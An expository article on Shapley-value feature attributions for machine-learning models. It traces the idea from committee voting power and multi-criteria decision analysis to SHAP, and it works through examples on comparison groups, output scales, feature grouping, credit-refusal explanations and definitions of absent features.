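# Explaining machine-learning outputs with influence measures from decision theory: how feature influence is defined and what it can reveal

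## Influence as marginal contribution: the idea and its origin

A trained machine-learning model is a function from inputs to an output. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, savings and address and return a credit score. A hospital's model might take a patient's test results and return the probability that a cancer will come back. The inputs are the model's features, and one set of their values, such as those for one applicant or patient, is a case. A feature attribution gives each feature of a case a number for its influence on the output. People ask for these numbers when the model is too complicated to read.

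A feature's contribution is easy to identify when a model adds separate points for each feature. If a credit score starts at 40 and adds 20 for a steady income and 10 for savings, an applicant with both scores 70, of which income clearly contributed 20 and savings 10. Contributions are harder to identify when features act together. Suppose the same model adds a further 20 points for applicants who have both a steady income and savings. Neither feature earns those points alone, and the model does not determine which feature they belong to, but an attribution still has to assign them.

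The best-known rule for doing so is the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 to value a player's position in a cooperative game. Its first well-known application was to voting, which is still the easiest example to follow.

### A vote in a small committee

Suppose a committee's chair holds 50 votes, its treasurer 49 and its secretary 1, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. The treasurer has almost as many votes as the chair but only as much influence as the secretary. The chair can pass a motion with the support of either one, but the two of them cannot pass one without the chair, because together they have only 50 votes.

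The gap between votes and influence is an old worry. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, who feared that the large states would have more power in the House of Representatives than their numbers warranted. (In the case that bothered Martin, they add, power and votes would have come out almost exactly proportional.)

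Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, offered a measure for people who design legislatures, on the grounds that a voting system can hide a bias that its designers neither intended nor suspected. Imagine the members joining the "yes" side one at a time. At some point the running total reaches 51, and the member who takes it there is pivotal. Three members can join in six different orders:

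| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| chair, treasurer, secretary | 50, 99, 100 | treasurer |
| chair, secretary, treasurer | 50, 51, 100 | secretary |
| treasurer, chair, secretary | 49, 99, 100 | chair |
| treasurer, secretary, chair | 49, 50, 100 | chair |
| secretary, chair, treasurer | 1, 51, 100 | chair |
| secretary, treasurer, chair | 1, 50, 100 | chair |

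A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of orders in which that member is pivotal. The chair gets 4/6, the treasurer 1/6 and the secretary 1/6. The three numbers sum to 1 because every order has exactly one pivotal member.

The other classic measure ignores the order. It considers all the ways the other members could vote and takes the share in which a member's own vote decides the result. The chair's two colleagues can vote in four ways, and the chair's vote decides the result in three of them, all except when both vote no. The treasurer's vote decides it in only one case out of four, when the chair votes yes and the secretary no, and the secretary's vote likewise decides it in one. These shares, 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, are the members' Banzhaf indices in absolute form, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who counted such combinations in 1965.

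The British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published an equivalent measure before Banzhaf, in 1946, as Felsenthal and Machover show, but researchers then forgot it for decades. Penrose started from how often a voter is on the winning side. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, the chair of this committee is on the winning side 7/8 of the time. A voter with no influence would be on it 1/2 of the time, by luck. The difference is 3/8, and twice that is the chair's influence, 3/4.

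The absolute Banzhaf numbers add up to 5/4 here. They have no fixed total, because two members' votes can both be decisive in the same vote. Many users rescale them to sum to 1, which gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Dubey and Shapley, in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979), describe the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices as comparable but not equivalent. In this committee, for example, the chair has 60 percent of the power on the rescaled Banzhaf index and 67 percent on the Shapley-Shubik index. Both indices are averages of the difference that a member makes by joining a given group of others, but they average those differences in different ways.

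### Criteria in a decision

The same idea appears in multi-criteria decision analysis, a field that helps people choose between options that do well on some criteria and badly on others. The analyst asks the decision-maker about their preferences and uses the answers to build a utility function, which gives every option an overall score. The decision-maker then wants to know why one option scored higher than another.

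If the utility function is a weighted sum, a criterion contributes its weight times the difference between the two options on that criterion. Real preferences often don't fit a weighted sum. Labreuche and Fossier, in *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value* (2018), give the example of a maritime patrol that ranks ships by how urgently it should intercept them. The criteria include suspicion of drug smuggling, suspicion of human smuggling, speed and closeness to the shore. Some criteria are redundant, so suspicion of drug smuggling adds nothing to the priority of a ship already strongly suspected of human smuggling. Others matter only in combination, since a suspicious ship that is easy to catch can wait, and so can a fast ship that nobody suspects. The weights alone therefore can't explain to an officer why one ship outranks another. If both ships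 are strongly suspected of human smuggling and only one is also suspected of carrying drugs, the drug criterion has zero influence on that comparison, however much weight it has elsewhere in the model.

Labreuche and Fossier get at the influence of a criterion by building hybrid options, which take some of their values from the first option and the rest from the second. A smaller example, from Labreuche, in *Interpretability methods in AI and a comparison with sensitivity analysis*, shows how this goes. There are three yes-or-no criteria, and the utility function is

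$$u(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)+4\max(x_2,x_3)+2\min(x_2,x_3).$$

An option that fails all three criteria has a utility of 0, and one that meets all three has a utility of 7. To explain the 7, we can start from the worse option and switch the criteria over one at a time. In the order 1, 2, 3, the utility rises from 0 to 1 to 5 to 7, so the criteria appear to contribute 1, 4 and 2. In the reverse order, it rises from 0 to 5 to 7 and stays there, so the third criterion appears to contribute 5, the second 2 and the first 0.

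There is no reason to prefer one order over the other. Splitting the 7 equally would hide how little the first criterion matters. Another option is to start with what each criterion contributes alone (1, 5 and 5, which sum to 11) and subtract a third of the surplus of 4 from each. But this gives the first criterion −1/3, even though meeting it never lowers the utility. Averaging each criterion's contributions over all six orders avoids both problems and gives 1/3, 10/3 and 10/3, which add up to 7.

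### The Shapley value

That average is the Shapley value, and the committee's Shapley-Shubik index is the same calculation. A general definition needs three terms. A coalition is a set of players treated as present, with the rest treated as absent. A payoff function $v$ gives every coalition a number, and gives the empty coalition 0. The marginal contribution of a player to a coalition is the change in payoff when that player joins it. The "players" can be anything for which these terms make sense:

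| | Committee | Comparison of two options | Output of a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | members | criteria | features |
| Payoff of a coalition | 1 if its votes carry the motion, otherwise 0 | utility of the hybrid option, minus utility of the first option | output when only the coalition's features are present, minus output when none are |
| Total to account for | 1 | difference in utility | difference in output |

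For a set $N$ of $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$, including the empty one. The square bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The $|S|$ players before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways, and the $n-|S|-1$ players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways.

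With three players, the fractions are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other players. In the committee, the chair adds nothing to the empty coalition and 1 to each of the other three coalitions, so the chair's value is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3, which matches the table of orders.

The values add up to the payoff of the full set of players. In any single order, the payoff starts at zero and each player's marginal contribution is the change when that player joins, so the contributions sum to the full payoff. Averaging over orders preserves this sum. Shapley also proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, or axioms (discussed in a later section).

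### A loan score

Here is the credit model from the beginning, with one more feature. For each applicant the model computes

$$\text{score}=40+20A+10B+20AB,$$

where $A$ is 1 for a steady income and 0 otherwise, $B$ is 1 for savings and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain group of postcodes. The model receives $C$ as an input and makes no use of it. The product $AB$ is 1 only when both $A$ and $B$ are, so the last term is an interaction: a joint effect that is not the sum of separate effects.

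The applicant in question has $A=B=C=1$ and scores 90. To apply the formula, we have to define what it means for a feature to be absent. The simplest choice is to replace the missing values with those of a single comparison input, called the baseline. Here the baseline is all zeros, which scores 40. The payoff of a coalition is then the score of a hybrid applicant minus 40, where the hybrid has the real values for the features in the coalition and zeros for the others. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, call this the baseline value function. It uses the same construction as the decision analysts' hybrid option.

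| Features present | Input (A, B, C) | Score | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 0 |
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 40 | 0 |
| A, B | 1, 1, 0 | 90 | 50 |
| A, C | 1, 0, 1 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C | 0, 1, 1 | 50 | 10 |
| A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | 90 | 50 |

Steady income adds 20 points when savings are absent and 40 when they are present. The formula weights these as

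$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\cdot 20+\tfrac16\cdot 40+\tfrac16\cdot 20+\tfrac13\cdot 40=30,$$

where the four terms belong to the empty coalition, $\{B\}$, $\{C\}$ and $\{B,C\}$. Savings add 10 without a steady income and 30 with one, and the same weights give 20. The postcode group never changes the score and gets 0. Together the three values make 50, which is 90 − 40.

A feature's Shapley value can be calculated more quickly by adding its separate effect to an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Here, steady income adds 20 points on its own, savings add 10, and each gets half of the 20 points from their interaction.

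Cruder methods fail on this example. Removing only the steady income from the full applicant lowers the score by 40, and removing only the savings lowers it by 30. These influences add up to 70, although the total difference is 50, because each includes the full interaction. Adding each feature separately to the baseline gives influences of 20 and 10, which leave out the interaction.

The 30 is an average over comparisons, some of which involve an applicant quite unlike the one who asked. The applicant who asked would lose 40 points by losing the steady income, and an applicant without savings would lose 20, so a change in steady income alone never moves anyone's score by 30.

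### How the measure reached machine learning

Statisticians were early users of Shapley values. Borgonovo and colleagues recount that in 2001 Lipovetsky and Conklin used them to divide the fit of a linear regression among its predictors. The payoff of a set of predictors was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that a regression on just those predictors accounts for. This credits features with a model's accuracy over a whole dataset rather than with a single output.

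Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the Shapley value to single outputs. They wanted a method that would work on any classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes), so that a hospital, for example, could switch to a better model without learning a new kind of explanation. Existing general methods masked one feature at a time and measured how the output changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko pointed out that this fails on "1 OR 1", an expression that is true if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When either input is masked, the other still guarantees that the result is true. Masking therefore gives both inputs zero influence, although together they fully determine the result.

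Considering all the coalitions fixes this. If neither input is known and every combination of zeros and ones is equally likely, the probability that the expression is true is 3/4. Once either input is known to be 1, the probability is 1. Whichever input comes first therefore adds 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 1/8. Štrumbelj and Kononenko started from the idea of splitting every interaction equally among the features involved, then proved that the result is the Shapley value. In one of their examples, a model predicted that a patient's breast cancer would not recur. Most of the credit went to the low number of affected lymph nodes, while the high proportion of removed nodes that were affected counted against the prediction.

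Most people now know the method as SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", a name introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing methods, three of them already based on Shapley values, all explain an output as a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. The other three were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour around one case, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace an output backwards through the layers of a neural network. Lundberg and Lee used a uniqueness result from game theory to argue that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties. They also published code to compute SHAP values. The starting value is usually the model's average output instead of its output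 at a single baseline, and the SHAP values add up to the difference between that average and the output for the case.

The loan attribution fits their form. It starts at 40 and adds 30 if $A$ is present, 20 if $B$ is present and 0 if $C$ is present. This additive model agrees with the real one when all the features are present (90) and when none are (40), but it need not agree in other cases. For steady income alone, it gives 70, while the real model gives 60. A sum of separate terms can't represent an interaction, and splitting the interaction equally makes the models agree when all or none of the features are present.

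### Where features differ from voters

The formula survived the move from committees to models unchanged. Two things around it did not.

One is the meaning of absence. When a committee member stays out of a coalition, the voting rules still settle whether the motion passes, so the game defines a payoff for every coalition. The loan model, by contrast, cannot return a score until $A$, $B$ and $C$ all have values, and Lundberg and Lee note that most models are like this. One solution is to train a new model for every set of features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in an earlier version of their method. This would take eight models for three features and over a million for twenty, and all but one would never be used outside the explanation. The alternative is to keep the one model and fill the gaps with substitute values, from a baseline or by averaging over many possible inputs.

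When a decision analyst compares two options, each option supplies the substitute values for the other. An analyst explaining a single option must choose a reference to compare it with, and that choice can change the answer greatly. In another of Labreuche's examples, an option scores 0.2 and 0.8 on two criteria, and its utility is the lower score, 0.2. Against a reference option that scores 0 on both criteria, each criterion contributes 0.1. Against a reference that scores 1 on both, the option falls short by 0.8, of which the first criterion accounts for 0.7 and the second for 0.1. Both calculations are correct, but the first calculation divides up what the option achieved, while the second divides up what it failed to achieve and so identifies the weak criterion. Any Shapley value reported for a feature also depends on a choice of reference, even if the report doesn't mention it.

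The second difference is in what is being divided. Shapley's theory concerns players who produce something together and then share it, so it is natural to require that the shares add up to the total. This requirement was already doubtful for votes. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that committees mostly decide whether or not to do something, and that such a decision does not produce winnings for the majority to split. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Shapley-Shubik index measures a voter's expected share of a prize, whereas Penrose and Banzhaf were measuring influence over the outcome, and that for decades researchers mistakenly treated this influence as something that could be shared out.

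Looking only at members' shares of the total voting power can make a gain in influence look like a loss. For example, a four-person committee needs three votes to pass a motion, and three members have one vote each while the fourth has none. If the fourth member is also given a vote, the first member's chance of casting a decisive vote rises from 1/4 to 3/8, because that member now needs agreement from any two of the other three. Yet the first member's share of the total voting power falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

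Decision analysts have run into the same difficulty. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2017), in *Axiomatization of an importance index for k-ary games*, consider how to measure the importance of a criterion across a whole utility function, and hold that the adding-up requirement "does not make sense in this context". It would force the importances to sum to the utility of the option with the highest level on every criterion. An example from Grabisch and Labreuche (2019), in *Interpretation of multicriteria decision making models with interacting criteria*, shows why this is awkward. A person's comfort in a room depends on temperature, humidity and air movement, and is greatest somewhere in the middle of each scale. The hottest, dampest and windiest room is about as unpleasant as the coldest, driest and stillest one, so the importances would have to sum to roughly zero, even though temperature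 affects comfort.

An attribution for a single case is easier to justify than that. It divides the gap between this output and the baseline's output, which is usually what the person asking wants explained, and numbers that add up to that gap are convenient. Still, no feature receives a share of the applicant's 50 points. The model determines that a steady income adds 20 points without savings and 40 with them. The figure of 30 also depends on a rule for averaging those two values, and someone can prefer a different rule without being wrong about the model.

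## Choosing the question, the output and the units to be credited

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.73. The bank approves scores of 0.74 and above, and the average applicant scores 0.70. SHAP values usually explain the gap between a case and the average, so this applicant's values would add up to +0.03. They would explain why she did slightly better than average, but she presumably wants to know why the bank refused her. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, uses a similar case to argue that a useful attribution has to start from the purpose of the person asking.

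Someone also has to decide which of the model's outputs to explain and what counts as one feature. The Shapley formula doesn't determine any of these choices, and each can change which feature gets the most credit.

### Why this output and not another

A contrastive question asks why one thing happened instead of another. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) takes the idea from psychologists who argue that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If marking software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so it makes sense to compare the essay with those that got an A− rather than with all the others.

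An ordinary SHAP explanation answers the question of why a model gave this output rather than the average output. This can be an odd question because, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, there may be no possible case with the average output.

If the values for absent features come from a group of comparison cases, a feature's attribution is the average of its attributions against each member of the group, so it is easy to change the question by changing the group. Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers at Lending Club, an American loan company, will default. The model gave one high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, which was too high for a loan.

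| Feature | Credit against all applicants (average score 0.14) | Credit against accepted applicants (average score 0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts get the most credit in both columns. But the last three features together get no credit in the first column and almost a third of the gap in the second, so a borrower who saw only the first column would think those three features had nothing to do with the refusal.

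The sign of a feature's influence can also change with the comparison group. If a refused applicant's income is above the average for all applicants but below the average for accepted ones, it counts in the applicant's favour in the first comparison and against them in the second. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) gives an example in which a feature appears to protect a refused applicant from refusal when the applicant is compared with the whole training set. It recommends comparing the applicant with similar cases that got the other outcome.

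### What the explanation is for

Watson lists four things people want from an explanation: to check a model for bias, to check that it works, to learn something about the world, and to find out what to change. These goals require different comparisons.

An auditor checking for bias wants to know what the model does, even in cases that rarely occur. To test whether the loan model in the previous section uses postcodes, the auditor can switch an applicant's postcode group, keep income and savings fixed, and see whether the score changes. The test works even if nobody in that postcode group has such savings.

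A hospital checking that its model works has less use for strange cases. The model may behave oddly on the records of a teenage grandmother, but the hospital is unlikely to treat one, so plausible patients make a better comparison.

A researcher who wants to learn about a disease also has to consider how the features affect each other. If being overweight raises blood pressure, then a comparison that changes weight and holds blood pressure fixed leaves out part of the effect of weight. The same goes for an applicant who wants advice, since changing one thing about her finances may change others. She also needs a comparison with people the bank approved, and one that concentrates on features she can do something about. (Whether attributions make good advice at all is a matter for a later section.)

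### Rational Shapley values

Watson's method turns the purpose into part of the calculation. The user starts by listing some actions $a$, some outcomes or hypotheses $h$, a utility $u(a,h)$ for each combination, and a probability for each $h$ given the evidence $E$. The expected utility of an action is

$$\sum_h p(h\mid E)\,u(a,h),$$

and a rational user takes the action for which this is highest. One of Watson's examples is a defendant deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a statistical tool whose risk scores judges in nine US states use in bail decisions. Suing is worth 5 if the tool is racially biased and −1 if it isn't, and not suing is worth 0. If the defendant thinks bias is as likely as not, suing has an expected utility of 2.

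Next, the user describes the comparison cases, which Watson calls the relevant subspace. This takes three decisions: which outcomes to contrast with the actual one, which features to restrict (for example, to people of the same age), and how the remaining features may vary. The user can propose several such groups. For each group $g$, the method computes Shapley values $\phi_g$ against it, treats them as new evidence, and works out the expected utility of the best action:

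$$r(g)=\max_a\sum_h p(h\mid \phi_g)\,u(a,h).$$

The attribution with the highest $r$ is the rational one for this user. If a group contains no cases, the method returns a failure for that group, which is also informative.

Watson tried this on three datasets. COMPAS's makers have not published its code, so for the auditing experiment Watson trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to imitate its violence scores. The data covered about 12,000 people arrested in one Florida county, and the features were age, prior offences, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex. Of the 264 people with the highest scores, 94 percent were African American, compared with 60 percent of the whole dataset. The comparison group was 356 people aged 33 or under who had at least one prior offence but scored in the lower half. The gap between Black and white defendants in the credit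 given to race was significantly larger when measured against this group than against the whole dataset. Race helps the forest imitate COMPAS's scores, but this does not establish that COMPAS itself receives race as an input.

The medical experiment used a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to 442 patients. When the patients with the worst predicted progression were compared with older men, a high-risk group, age and sex received almost no credit, while body mass index and blood pressure kept large shares. Watson then imagined two patients with identical records, Bert, who would rather give up fat, and Ernie, who would rather give up carbohydrates. Each was given a different comparison group. Body mass index got 95 points and blood pressure 29 for Bert, compared with 43 and 67 for Ernie. These figures fit the diets they prefer, because Watson assumes that a low-fat diet is slightly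 better for losing weight and that a low-carbohydrate diet also lowers blood pressure.

In the credit experiment, a model trained on German loan data gave 189 applicants scores between 0.70 and 0.74, just short of approval. One of them is the applicant from the start of this section, whom Watson names Ruth. Compared with successful applicants of the same gender and marital status, her age lowered her score by 0.168 in log-odds (a scale explained below) and the length of her loan lowered it by 0.115. The loan's size helped slightly, even though it was above the group's average. Ruth can't change her age, so the attribution suggests a shorter loan. Watson does not report rerunning the model with one.

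Ruth's case seems to me the most convincing of the three, and it needs very little of the machinery.

Her score is above the average, so an average-based attribution cannot explain why she was refused, but a comparison with approved applicants can. Choosing by expected utility adds less. In Watson's formula, the probabilities of the outcomes do not depend on the action. With the utilities given, Bert does better on a low-fat diet whether or not his prognosis improves, so no attribution could change his choice. To help him, the formula would need to include the probability of improvement under each diet.

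The formula also favours attributions that raise the user's expected payoff. Suppose one attribution raises the defendant's probability of bias to 0.8 and another lowers it to 0.1. The first makes suing worth 3.8. The second makes suing worth −0.4, so the defendant does not sue and gets 0. The method picks the first, even if the second is better evidence and would have prevented a lawsuit not worth bringing. The value of information, which a later section covers, avoids this by averaging over the possible signals before one arrives. Watson considers the danger of confirmation bias and replies that the group a user hopes for may be empty, that results from a handful of cases will be unstable, and that users who state their choices openly invite others to dispute them. These are good defences against fishing for a result, but they do not change the scoring rule.

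Watson also proves that rational Shapley values are the only attributions that both satisfy Shapley's conditions and maximise the user's expected utility. The proof assumes that if another group gave a higher expected utility, the user must have specified the relevant group wrongly, which makes the result nearly true by definition.

The underlying claim is that the best explanation depends on who is asking. The examples support a modest version of this claim, that people with different purposes should ask for different comparisons. Once they have fixed the model, the output, the comparison cases and the averaging rule, the numbers are the same for everyone, whatever their utilities. The person asking need not always choose the comparison. A regulator may prefer to set one for everybody, so that a lender can't pick whichever gives the most convenient reason.

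### Probability, log-odds or decision

Many models that sort cases into two classes compute the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which convert directly into a probability $p$. The user then applies a cutoff to get a yes or a no. Attributions can differ across these three outputs, even though raising the log-odds always raises the probability and never turns a yes into a no.

They don't. Suppose the log-odds that an applicant will repay start at −2, a steady income adds 3 and savings add 1. The probability is then 0.12 with neither, 0.27 with savings alone, 0.73 with a steady income alone and 0.88 with both. These are the Shapley values for an applicant with both, compared with one who has neither:

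| Output | Steady income | Savings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| log-odds | 3 | 1 |
| probability | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| approval at a probability of 0.5 or more | 1 | 0 |
| approval at a probability of 0.8 or more | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At the lower cutoff, a steady income is enough for approval and savings make no difference. At the higher cutoff, the applicant needs both, so income and savings share the credit equally.

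Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million cases to see how often such disagreements occur. Their model had two independent features, one of which varied twice as much as the other. In one typical setting, the Shapley values for log-odds and probability had opposite signs in 11 percent of cases and differed on the most important feature in 6 percent. For log-odds and the decision, the figures were 24 and 11 percent. When both features varied very little, log-odds and probability almost always agreed, because the curve that links them is nearly straight over a short stretch.

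This is partly because a feature's spread matters on some scales and not on others. For log-odds in this model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Suppose two features have equal coefficients and are both 0.1 above their means, and a bank approves every applicant with above-average log-odds. The two features get equal credit for the log-odds. But if the first varies a lot between applicants and the second hardly varies, learning the first feature's value nearly settles the decision, while learning the second's does not. The first therefore gets more credit for the decision.

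Averaging raises the same problem. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of two equally likely cases with log-odds of 0 and 4. Their average log-odds is 2, but their average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the user acts on, so a refused applicant would get an attribution of the decision. This is reasonable, but the decision changes abruptly at the cutoff, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different attributions. The gap between a refused applicant and accepted applicants is also always 1, whether the refused applicant was just below the cutoff or far below it. An attribution of the log-odds or the probability, compared with accepted applicants, preserves this difference.

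### What counts as one feature

In the previous section's loan example, the attribution gave 30 points to a steady income and 20 to savings. Suppose the bank now records a steady income as two features, a permanent contract and a full year in the job, and the model counts the income as steady only if the applicant has both. Every applicant gets the same score, but the attribution changes to 16⅔ points for each of the three features. The 20 points for a steady income on its own now come from an interaction between two features. The further 20 points for having both income and savings come from an interaction between all three, so savings get a third of those points instead of half and lose 3⅓ points.

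Adding the values for the contract and the year in the job doesn't undo this, because they sum to 33⅓, not 30. As *groupShapley* (2021) explains, the Shapley values of a group's features don't always sum to the Shapley value of the group.

In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed fixing this by averaging only over the orders in which members of a group join one after another. Savings then join either before both parts of the income, adding 10, or after both, adding 30, so their average is again 20. The contract and the year in the job get 15 each. Owen's values within a group always add up to the Shapley value of the group as a whole.

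Grouping features also prevents comparisons with records that nobody could have. Sudjianto and Burakov keep an applicant's credit limit, balance and utilisation (the share of the limit in use) together, because replacing only one would make the three inconsistent.

Even the way a single feature is coded can change its measured influence. In tests on American income data, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that grouping exact ages into bands could move age by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features. Whoever prepares the data could use this to make age look unimportant.

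Groups can contain smaller groups, as in the maritime patrol's model for ranking ships. There, Labreuche and Fossier arrange the criteria in a tree. The top node, a ship's priority, has three branches: a mismatch between the ship's broadcast identity and the radar, suspicion of smuggling (drugs or people), and ability to escape (closeness to the shore, and speed, which divides again into current and maximum speed). A commander may want the whole tree and a provincial governor only the top of it. Labreuche and Fossier ask for an influence index that satisfies six axioms:

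- The influence of a criterion depends only on the utilities of the two options and their hybrids.
- A criterion that never changes the utility of a hybrid has no influence.
- Two interchangeable criteria directly under the same node have equal influence.
- If a utility function is the sum of two others, its influences are the sums of theirs.
- The influence of the top node is the whole difference in utility, and the influence of any other node with branches is the sum of the influences directly below it.
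- Hiding the details below one node does not change the influence of nodes elsewhere in the tree.

They state that only one index satisfies all six, but omit the proof for lack of space. This index averages marginal contributions over the orders that keep the criteria of every branch together. It equals the Shapley value when there are no branches and the Owen value when there is one level of groups.

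In their example, a ship that nobody suspects of smuggling develops an identity mismatch, speeds up and nears the shore. Its priority rises from 0 to 2/3, of which the mismatch contributes 1/2 and the ability to escape 1/6. For a ship already under suspicion, the same changes raise the priority from 1/3 to 1, but the mismatch contributes 1/6 and the ability to escape 1/2. The mismatch is mostly a sign of illegal activity, so it adds little when the patrol already suspects the ship. If we ignored the tree and averaged over all orders, the mismatch's contribution in the first case would be 8/15 instead of 1/2.

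The index is unique only for a given tree. The patrol's tree comes from the commander's preferences, so it is part of the model. Most machine-learning models have no such tree, and an analyst who adds one is making an assumption. The assumption may be a natural one, as in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), which groups the pixels of an image into nested regions.

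### Explaining a refusal of credit

Lenders often have a legal duty to explain a refusal. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons, or to tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. A low score is not a sufficient reason. The reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually considered or scored. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official interpretations describe several ways to select the reasons, including comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the passing score.

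The choice of comparison group can change an explanation substantially. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had only just passed, chosen first at random and then for their similarity to the applicant. The main reason for refusal differed between the two comparisons for 32 percent of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risks changed it for only about 7 percent.

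In the starkest case, selected for the size of the change, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 to a log-odds gap of 1.76 (other features partly offset them), and credit use contributed almost nothing. The similar group also had late payments but used only 27 percent of their credit on average. In that comparison, credit use contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. The lender would still have to decide what to write in the letter, because the contribution of credit use is a total for several features and does not show whether the problem was the balance, the limit or the utilisation.

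European law puts more weight on how the decision was made. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile operator had refused a contract worth ten euros a month. The court held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). Providing the algorithm or a list of every step of the computation does not meet this duty.

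Newer EU laws also provide for explanations. For certain high-risk systems, Article 86 of the AI Act provides for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless another EU law already grants one. Under *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, people whose creditworthiness a lender assesses automatically can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026 and cover "buy now, pay later" loans, although Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* reports that implementation still varies between countries. None of these rules prescribes a comparison group, an output scale or a way of grouping features, so two lenders using the same model could give the same applicant different main reasons and both describe the model correctly.

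## Deciding what an absent feature means

Once a lender has chosen an output and a comparison group, it still has to decide how to fill in the absent features. Suppose a coalition contains only an applicant's postcode. The lender could replace the missing income with that of one standard applicant, of applicants in general, or of applicants from the same postcode. These choices give different payoffs, and so different Shapley values, for the same model and applicant.

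### Four definitions

In the formulas below, $f$ is the model and $x$ is the case. The features in the coalition $S$ keep their actual values, $x_S$, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features.

The baseline definition takes the missing values from a single comparison input $b$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})-f(b).$$

Filling in absent features from a baseline input $b$ takes only one run of the model per coalition, but someone has to choose $b$. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, and that switching between zeros, means and medians can change the attribution fundamentally. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, see some advantage in having to choose. For a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, they suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's age and anything else the applicant can't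 change, so that those features get no credit.

The marginal definition replaces the single input with a random case $X$ from the reference distribution, and takes the average, written $E$:

$$v(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]-E[f(X)].$$

To find the payoff of the postcode alone, the lender takes many applicants, overwrites their postcodes with this applicant's, leaves their other features as they were, and averages the scores. The comparison groups in the previous section worked in this way. (Software averages over a limited sample of cases, which adds an error that a later section covers.)

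The conditional definition overwrites nothing:

$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]-E[f(X)].$$

Here the lender averages the scores of applicants who really have this postcode. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values this way. However, every coalition needs its own conditional distribution, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that errors in estimating these distributions carry over into the attributions. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm therefore used the marginal definition as an approximation. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version for models built from decision trees, use the marginal definition by default.

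The causal definition asks what would happen if someone changed the features in the world:

$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]-E[f(X)].$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do* notation to distinguish setting a value from observing it. A wet street is evidence of rain, but hosing down a street doesn't make rain more likely. When payoffs are defined with *do*, the payoff of the postcode is the change in the average score if people moved to that postcode, including any effect of the move on their incomes. Calculating it requires a causal model of the features.

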